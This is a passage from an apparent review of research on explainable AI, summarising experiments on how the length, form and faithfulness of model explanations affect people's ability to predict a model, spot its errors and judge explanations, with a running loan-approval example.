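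The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest \$100,000 and chose ten typical apartments on which the two versions agreed. For those apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature displays are a short and a long explanation of the same outputs. They fit equally well, but only because the researchers selected cases where they would. Participants also believed they were looking at the model itself, not a surrogate for it.

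**Predicting the model.** People who saw the clear two-feature version were much better at guessing what the model would predict. Their advantage over the average of the other three versions was about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 1.0 in the second, which repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth. These figures are converted from the reported test statistics. People who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors, larger even than those of people who saw no coefficients. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments. The black-box groups had seen ten predictions in a practice round, so they could rely on a rough sense of the prices. The eight-coefficient group may have tried to calculate the price from the coefficients and got it wrong.

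**Following the model when it helps.** People's own estimates were worse than the model's, so they would have done better to copy it. The researchers expected people to stay closer to the clear two-feature model than to the eight-feature black box, and found no significant difference in any of the three experiments that tested this. The first was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of \$50,000. In the third, they also asked for an estimate $u_1$ before participants saw the model's prediction $m$ and another, $u_2$, afterwards, and calculated

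$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who first estimates \$600,000, sees that the model predicts \$1,000,000 and settles on \$800,000 has a weight of 0.5. This measure showed no significant difference either. But these comparisons vary both the number of features and whether people can see the coefficients. An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, which is more informative about length, found that people who saw eight coefficients deviated further from the model's predictions than the other groups did.

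**Catching the model's mistakes.** The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model overpriced it, since the two extra bathrooms alone added \$700,000. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The number of features seemed to make little difference, so the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. The effect appeared again, which means that even a very short explanation made people worse at noticing an error.

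The researchers suggest that the coefficients may distract people from the odd combination of rooms, or that people who can work out what the model will predict may anchor on that inflated figure. Anchoring on their own prediction can't be the whole cause, because the fourth experiment no longer asked people to predict the model's output. A message pointing out the unusual combination removed the difference between the clear and black-box versions. In the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, there was no difference to begin with.

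In these results, shorter explanations helped people predict a model's output but did not measurably help them notice when that output was clearly wrong. "Understanding a model" can refer to either ability. Someone may know exactly what the model will predict for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and still not notice that the prediction is absurd.

### Rules and weights at equal fidelity

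In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used real surrogates and controlled their fidelity. They trained one small neural network to classify wines by quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, with six attributes for each task. They replaced the labels with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about mushrooms. Each participant saw a decision tree, a linear model with a weight for each attribute, or a random mixture of the two. The researchers chose the test cases so that every surrogate matched its network on 90% of them.

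They also varied the size of the explanations, using trees two or three questions deep and linear models with three or six nonzero weights. Each of the 340 participants, recruited online, predicted the network's output 40 times, then tried 40 times to reverse the output by changing one attribute. Participants could see the explanation on some trials and had to remember it on others.

Size had no significant effect on accuracy in either task, in the most direct test so far of whether a shorter surrogate helps at equal fidelity. But the range of sizes was narrow, since a tree three questions deep is still small. If participants were spread evenly, each size of each form had only about 57 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Rawshan and colleagues dropped size from the rest of their analysis and don't give separate accuracies for small and large explanations. They also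 didn't measure speed, and in the alien experiments longer explanations mainly slowed people down.

The form of the explanation did matter, but which form worked better depended on the data. On the mushroom data, people who could see the explanation correctly predicted the network's output 78.7% of the time with a tree and 65.6% with a linear model's weights. Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because the mushroom data contain more nonlinear relationships, which a linear model can't show. On the wine data, people working from memory were correct 63.9% of the time after seeing a tree and 72.3% after seeing weights.

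When a tree was hidden and people had to remember it, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Hiding weights made no significant difference. An auditor who can reread the rules may therefore need a different form of explanation than an applicant who heard them once over the phone.

A person who followed a surrogate perfectly would have scored 90%. If people departed from the surrogate equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, a score of 78.7% means they gave the tree's answer about 86% of the time. For the weights on mushrooms, the figure is about 70%. So most errors came from misreading or ignoring the explanation, especially with weights, rather than from differences between the surrogate and the network.

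Reversing the output was harder. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with trees. On mushrooms, the forms did not differ significantly. People who had seen trees made smaller changes, probably because they remembered exact thresholds and moved an attribute just past one. If the tree splits wines at an alcohol content of 11 but the network's output changes only at 11.6, raising the alcohol content from 10.8 to 11.1 reverses the tree's output but not the network's.

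So fidelity was equal for the first task but not necessarily for the second. The 90% refers to the cases as participants first saw them. Success at reversing an output depends on how well the surrogate matches the network on the edited cases, and the researchers did not control that match. Participants may therefore have done better with weights on wine because the linear model had the better boundary, not because they understood it better.

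Earlier comparisons of rules and weights had also given conflicting results. Rawshan and colleagues cite one study in which rules let people predict a model with less effort and more precision, and another in which LIME's weights did better than rules. They conclude that neither form is better in general.

### A model of how people read explanations

To find out why a form of explanation helps or fails, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud as they used trees and weights. They identified seven strategies and built them into CoXAM, a computer model of the reader that works in three steps.

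1. It stores each weight, or each part of a tree, as a separate item in memory. An item is easier to recall if the reader has used it often and recently.
2. Each strategy turns the items into evidence for one answer. Clear evidence leads to a quick and reliable answer, while mixed evidence leads to a slow and uncertain one.
3. A controller picks the strategy with the best balance between being right and being quick.

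The balance in the third step is

$$V=U-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

where $U$ is the probability that the answer is right, $\mathbb{E}[T]$ the expected time in seconds and $\gamma$ the price the reader puts on a second. When simulated readers on the wine task had both forms available, following the tree took about 9.1 seconds and judging the weights about 11.1. Suppose the tree gives the right answer 78% of the time and the weights 80%. A reader who puts the price of a second at 0.02 values the tree at $0.78-0.182=0.598$ and the weights at $0.80-0.222=0.578$, and so follows the tree. CoXAM did generally prefer the tree in this setting, although the weights were slightly more accurate.

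People forget trees more easily than weights, perhaps because following a tree from memory requires recalling every item on the path. For a tree three questions deep, a reader has to recall an attribute, a threshold and a branch for each question, and then the label at the end, which makes ten items. If each item has a 95% chance of being recalled, the reader recalls all ten about 60% of the time. A reader who forgets one of six weights can still add up the other five.

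CoXAM also offers a possible reason for the null result on size, which is that readers can skip parts of an explanation. One student ignored attributes that contributed little to the total, and another looked mainly at a mushroom's height and width. This works when the question has only two possible answers, because the largest contributions usually determine the answer. It works less well for estimating a price to the nearest \$100,000, where the small contributions add up. That may be why eight coefficients hurt people's performance in the apartment experiments while six weights did no measurable harm here.

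The simulated accuracies correlated strongly with participants' accuracies for prediction ($r=0.91$, typical error 1.8 percentage points). The match was weaker for reversing outputs ($r=0.72$, typical error 5.5 points). But Rawshan and colleagues adjusted CoXAM to each participant's answers and then compared it with averages from the same participants. The agreement shows that these strategies could produce the results, but it is little evidence of how well CoXAM would predict results for new readers or longer explanations. They recommend CoXAM for forming hypotheses and say that studies with real users remain essential.

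### When an explanation is too short

An explanation can also leave out something its reader needs. Lage and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Todd Kulesza and co-authors varied how sound (containing nothing but the truth) and how complete (containing the whole truth) the explanations of a recommender system were. They found that completeness was important for giving participants an accurate picture of how the system worked, which is a reason to be wary of cutting content to save space. However, the study was qualitative, and it didn't compare explanations that covered the system equally well, since an incomplete explanation omits part of the system by definition.

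Explanations with the same outputs can still differ in completeness, for example if one version of rule B adds that income has no effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their results. People who saw the two-feature model could also see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it too crude. They might have judged it differently if they had been told that those facts would not improve its predictions.

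The length of an explanation also affects how much people rely on a system. According to Lage and colleagues, a 2015 study of decision support for clinicians by Adrian Bussone and co-authors found that very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. Whether a shorter explanation is better therefore depends on how often the system is right.

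In the medical setting in 2018, each new concept in an explanation raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points and response time by nearly 5 seconds. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a demanding explanation may make people think more slowly and carefully. The 2019 experiments, which used three tasks instead of one, showed no such gain in accuracy, so the 2018 gain may be due to chance or specific to checking a recommendation.

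### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives people surrogates of the same black box that vary widely in length but have the same form and equal fidelity on both the original and the altered cases. The apartment experiments had equal outputs on selected cases, but they compared two versions of a model rather than surrogates of a black box, and tested only two sizes. *Rules or Weights?* used surrogates with equal fidelity on the original cases, but all its explanations were short.

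The loan example could be the basis for such an experiment. A researcher can split rule B by income into two rules, as in the longer rule, or into four, eight or sixteen, without changing any possible applicant's decision. Any difference between groups who read different versions would then come from the length and the added mention of income. The researcher could also replace income and district with invented attributes, as in the alien studies, to remove the effect of what people expect from a bank.

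A second part would compare surrogates with different content, such as A and C. Both match the log equally well, so the researcher could first test people on logged applicants. The next test would use applicants with only their district changed. A reader who follows either surrogate correctly will be wrong about the model in these cases, so the researcher would have to score each answer against both the model and the surrogate that reader saw.

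Participants would need to predict the model's outputs, say what would change them, find a mistake planted in the model, and answer some of the questions under a time limit. The time limit matters because people in the alien experiments could stay accurate by slowing down. The groups would also have to be large. The first apartment experiment had about 250 people in each group, while *Rules or Weights?* would have had about 28 for each combination of form, size and dataset if it had divided its participants evenly.

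## Whether explanations that people find coherent are ones they understand

Asking people which explanation they prefer is much easier than testing what they can do with it, and researchers often rely on their answers. This works only if people prefer the explanations they understand. Psychologists have mostly studied these preferences with explanations of illnesses and everyday events rather than of machine-learning models, but their results suggest how much people's preferences can reveal about their understanding.

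### How much evidence it takes to give up a simple explanation

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two others cause one each, so the alien has either the first disease or both of the others. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Of these students, 39% said it was more likely, another 39% said one disease was enough, and 17% cited simplicity.

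Another 144 students were also told how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. For one group, 50 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both of the other two, which makes the pair about ten times as likely as the single disease. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens with and without each disease instead of totals. The table shows how many students chose the single disease, and how many would have chosen it if the share of students choosing it had matched its probability.

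| Single disease : both others | Share that matches the probability | Students given totals | Students shown individual aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 : 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo estimated that the students given totals behaved as if the simpler explanation started out about four times as likely, and then adjusted for the frequencies roughly as they should. At a ratio of 1 to 2, for example, the odds become 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, which matches the 67% in the table. The students who saw individual aliens behaved as if the simpler explanation started out about twice as likely.

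Both diagnoses make the symptoms certain, so only the frequencies should matter, and the extra factor of four is a mistake. But each student made only one choice, so the factor describes the mix of answers in a group and may not describe what any one student believed.

Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have affected what students remembered. In the third experiment, they estimated how common each disease was after making their choice. The single disease affected just under 7% of the aliens. At the 1-to-2 ratio, students who had chosen it estimated 19% on average, and the others estimated 8%. At 1 to 10, the averages were 29% and 10%. That difference was not significant on its own, but it was when Lombrozo combined the data from both ratios. An auditor who has chosen a simple explanation might similarly overestimate how often models work that way.

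A final experiment gave students the combined frequency, telling them that about 73 aliens had both diseases and 50 had the single one. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who had to work out the combined frequency themselves. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had less effect, with 46% still choosing the single disease. So people seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they are unsure of the probabilities. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider the possibility that people then use simplicity as a cue both to how likely an explanation was beforehand and to how well it accounts for the observations.

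### Why people sometimes prefer more detail

People can prefer more complex explanations when the explanations come from everyday life. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes research in which Zemla and colleagues collected 24 answers from Reddit to eight questions about subjects such as history and public health. Each of 235 people rated one answer, and the answers rated as more complex also tended to be rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.49. In a controlled follow-up, participants saw one of two causal mechanisms or both together, and they preferred the explanation with both.

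Two mechanisms together can't be more likely than either alone, by the principle that van Fraassen used in his reply to Glymour. Participants who preferred both therefore weren't just choosing the more probable explanation, unless they took a single mechanism to mean that nothing else contributed. They may have wanted enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

The Reddit ratings also distinguished internal coherence from agreement with what the reader already knew. Internal coherence correlated with quality at 0.82, and agreement with prior knowledge at 0.47. When the analysis included both, only internal coherence significantly predicted quality. This is weak evidence that people care more about how an explanation's parts fit together than about whether it matches what they already know, because there were only 24 explanations. The same person also rated both quality and coherence,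 so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it highly on everything.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, offer a way to reconcile the two preferences. Simple explanations usually have a higher prior probability but often account for the observations less well. Suppose a café has closed. There was a 20% chance that only its rent would rise, which would give it a 30% chance of closing. There was a 10% chance that its rent would rise and a rival would also open, which would give it a 90% chance of closing. The simple explanation has a joint probability of 6% and the complex one 9%, so the complex one is more likely. If closure were certain in both situations, the figures would be 20% and 10%, and the simple explanation would be more likely.

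Lombrozo's aliens are like the second case, since either diagnosis fully accounts for the symptoms. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple and a complex explanation. They preferred the simple one most strongly when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as with Lombrozo's diseases. The preference was modest when one cause competed with two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure.

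Two surrogates that match every logged output fit the log equally well, even if one is longer. Readers may not realize this, and rule B might seem too simple to explain a lending decision. Lim (2018), in *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?*, tries to unite the findings on simple and complex explanations under complexity matching, the idea that a complicated event seems to call for a complicated explanation. A reader who assumes that banks use complicated models could then reject B just because it is short.

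People's ratings of explanations partly reflect how useful the explanations are, but a preference for detail can also raise them. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports three studies in which people rated an explanation higher when it supported the inferences their task required. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Process of Explanations*, Bechlivanidis and co-authors found that people often prefer concrete explanations to abstract ones, as long as the concrete ones still make clear which properties caused the outcome.

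### Explanations that address what users expect

An explanation can also address a reader's expectations without confirming them. Zukerman describes a 2024 study by Maruf and co-authors that compared conservative explanations, which reduce a reader's surprise, with unifying explanations, which show how widely their reasons apply. Both kinds explained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. A unifying explanation might add that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with four doors and a large boot.

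A unifying version of rule B could add that the model approved all 600 logged applicants from N, while the conservative version adds that income has no effect. Participants in the study liked the two kinds about equally and gave them similar ratings for completeness, helping them understand the AI, avoiding unnecessary information and making them want to act on the prediction.

So addressing users' expectations had no clear advantage over stating how widely the reasons apply. But these are all opinions, and two explanations with equal ratings could still teach different things. A refused applicant who reads the conservative version of B learns that a raise won't help. One who reads the unifying version has to work that out, and might not, because everyone in the log with a high income lives in N.

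### Ratings and simulation accuracy when the explanation gets worse

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines plausibility as whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable to people, and utility as whether it helps them achieve a goal. Plausibility combines appearing coherent with appearing understandable, and neither guarantees that the reader can use the explanation. To test whether they can, researchers have to compare people's opinions of the explanation with their performance when using it.

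*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with explanations made less faithful by set amounts. 200 online participants saw wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random pattern with a peak added for class A or a valley for class B. The added peak or valley covered 15% of the curve, in a random position, and the random pattern had others of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part that supposedly determined the class, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

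For one group, the highlighted region matched the added part completely. For the other three groups, the researchers moved the region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the added part. The heatmaps looked equally polished in every group. Participants predicted the AI's class for 20 curves and learned the right answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. They also described the rule they thought the AI used. Guessing would average 50% accuracy.

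| Overlap | Average simulation accuracy | Described the right rule | Described a wrong rule | Described no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, and reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Among the participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, some predicted very well and others did little better than guessing, which the averages don't show. With less faithful heatmaps, fewer people did well, and nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 75%.

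People's opinions of their own understanding fell much less. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at an overlap of 70% and 37% at 55%. So about 20 of the 50 people in the 70% group said that they understood the AI, although none of them could predict it reliably.

Participants' five ratings correlated strongly with one another, at 0.65 to 0.83, but none had an average correlation above 0.24 with simulation accuracy. The correlations with accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps and mostly close to zero in the other groups. Ratings were therefore least informative when the explanation was misleading, which is when a designer most needs a warning. Within the group with correct heatmaps, ratings were related to accuracy only in the half that already predicted well. The two halves had 23 and 28 people, so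 those correlations are imprecise.

Participants had no reason to expect either a peak or a valley, so the high ratings can't have come from agreement with prior beliefs. The polished look of the heatmaps may have been enough to produce them. With a familiar subject, agreement with prior beliefs would be another reason for ratings to differ from understanding.

Baer and colleagues cite six earlier studies that also found a gap between what people said about explanations and what they could do. They also describe an experiment by Kares and co-authors comparing three ways of highlighting the important parts of a photograph. Which method was best depended on whether it was judged by users' ratings, tests of their understanding or automatic measures.

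People can also underrate their understanding. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), people with modeling experience answered questions about logistic models and about an alternative called LAMs, which replace the logistic curve with straight-line pieces. Their success rate was 3 to 16 percentage points higher with LAMs. They generally read the LAM explanations correctly but weren't confident that they had, so a designer who went only by confidence might have discarded explanations that people were using correctly. The paper recommends giving users a way to check their interpretation.

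### Predicting a model without knowing its rule

Simulation accuracy is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because people can predict an AI's outputs without being able to describe its rule. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 described the AI's rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule, such as a general trend in the curve, and two described none.

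These people were not just lucky. A guesser has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more out of 20, so we would expect fewer than one such score among 51 guessers. The nine had learned something that let them predict the AI, but they either couldn't put it into words or had the wrong idea of what it was. Baer and colleagues suggest that some may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate picture of the AI's rule. They also warn that an abstract pattern is hard to describe in a few sentences. Two people who sorted the answers independently disagreed about 27 of the 200 at first.

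Conversely, with an overlap of 85%, nine of the 17 people who described the right rule predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. Some may have mentioned "peaks" without knowing how to use them.

High simulation accuracy shows that a person can predict the model's outputs in cases like those tested, but it is weaker evidence that they know why the model gives those outputs. The difference matters when someone has to justify a decision or anticipate an unfamiliar case. For example, a loan clerk who has learned to predict which applications the bank's model will refuse might still give applicants the wrong reasons.

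The problem is probably worse for heatmaps than for short lists of rules. People shown heatmaps have to infer the rule from many examples, whereas people given rule B can simply read it. With rules, the more likely problem is that people can recite the rule but misapply it. Researchers can test for both problems by asking participants to predict outputs and to describe the rule.

### Language models in place of human participants

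Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to play the user and predict the outputs of the model being explained. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these simulated users can score highly without relying much on the explanations.

They tested four language models on text classifiers, including one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a simulated user that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet simulated users that saw only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

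Three of the four language models scored slightly higher on average with explanations, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower. Explanations with very different content could lead to the same score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Simulated users scored 71.2% on average with either method. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

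Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents a simulated user from relying on what it knows about surgeons, but it also lets an explanation raise the score just by revealing what a label means. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that only linked each label to the name of its class. It got higher scores than every other concept-based method in the comparison, though it contains no information about how the classifier makes its predictions.

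These results don't prove that the simulated users ignored the explanations. The gains were clearest on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helped less. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test, adding a comparison that reveals only the labels, and using several language models.

Human participants can take the same shortcut. A loan officer who has never seen an explanation, and who approves everyone with an income of at least 40, would predict all 1,000 decisions in the bank's log correctly. A researcher who had given the officer rule A might credit the rule with this perfect score, but the officer would score just as high after being given rule B and not believing it. Simulation accuracy can show whether people used an explanation only if the test includes cases where the explanation and their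 own expectations lead to different answers.

### A test of coherence at equal fit

The experiments described so far do not show whether agreement with prior beliefs helps people understand an explanation. The bail experiment varied that agreement at nearly equal fidelity but measured trust, not understanding. Baer and colleagues measured understanding but used a task about which nobody had expectations. They suggest a follow-up that would separately vary whether the AI is right about the task and whether the explanation is right about the AI. This would show whether people notice a flaw in an AI's reasoning when an explanation describes the flaw accurately.

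Researchers could turn the loan example into a similar test by writing two lending programs, one that uses only income and one that uses only the district. Both programs would make the same decisions about the logged applicants. Participants would first say what they expect a lender to consider, then see some logged decisions together with rule A or rule B. Each rule has one condition and fits those decisions perfectly, so the rules differ mainly in whether people expect them.

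| Program | Participants who see rule A | Participants who see rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses income | Expected and faithful | Unexpected and unfaithful |
| Uses the district | Expected but unfaithful | Unexpected but faithful |

Participants would rate their rule and then predict decisions on high earners from S and low earners from N. The researchers would score each prediction against both the rule and the program.

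Someone who ignores rule A and relies on expectations will often give the same answers as someone who follows it. The experiment therefore needs a group with no explanation and a group that sees the same kind of rule with meaningless names for the features. Suppose that, without an explanation, 80% of answers agree with A and 20% with B, and that people shown the rules follow A 95% of the time and B 85% of the time. Final accuracy is 10 points higher for A, but the improvement is larger for B, at 65 points compared with 15, though B also had much more room to improve. If people follow the rule with meaningless names 90% of the time, a fairer conclusion is that agreement with expectations raises accuracy by five points and conflict with them lowers it by five.

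If participants gave A higher ratings but followed both rules equally well, their preference would not be evidence that they understood A better. If they also followed A more accurately, that would be evidence that coherence with prior beliefs makes a rule easier to understand. This would help them predict the program's decisions if it uses income. But if it uses the district, the participants who followed A most accurately would make the most mistakes about the program, because they would expect it to approve every high earner from S.

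Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 150 per group if scores varied as much as they had assumed. Scores in their group with fully correct heatmaps varied more than that, so even more people could be needed.
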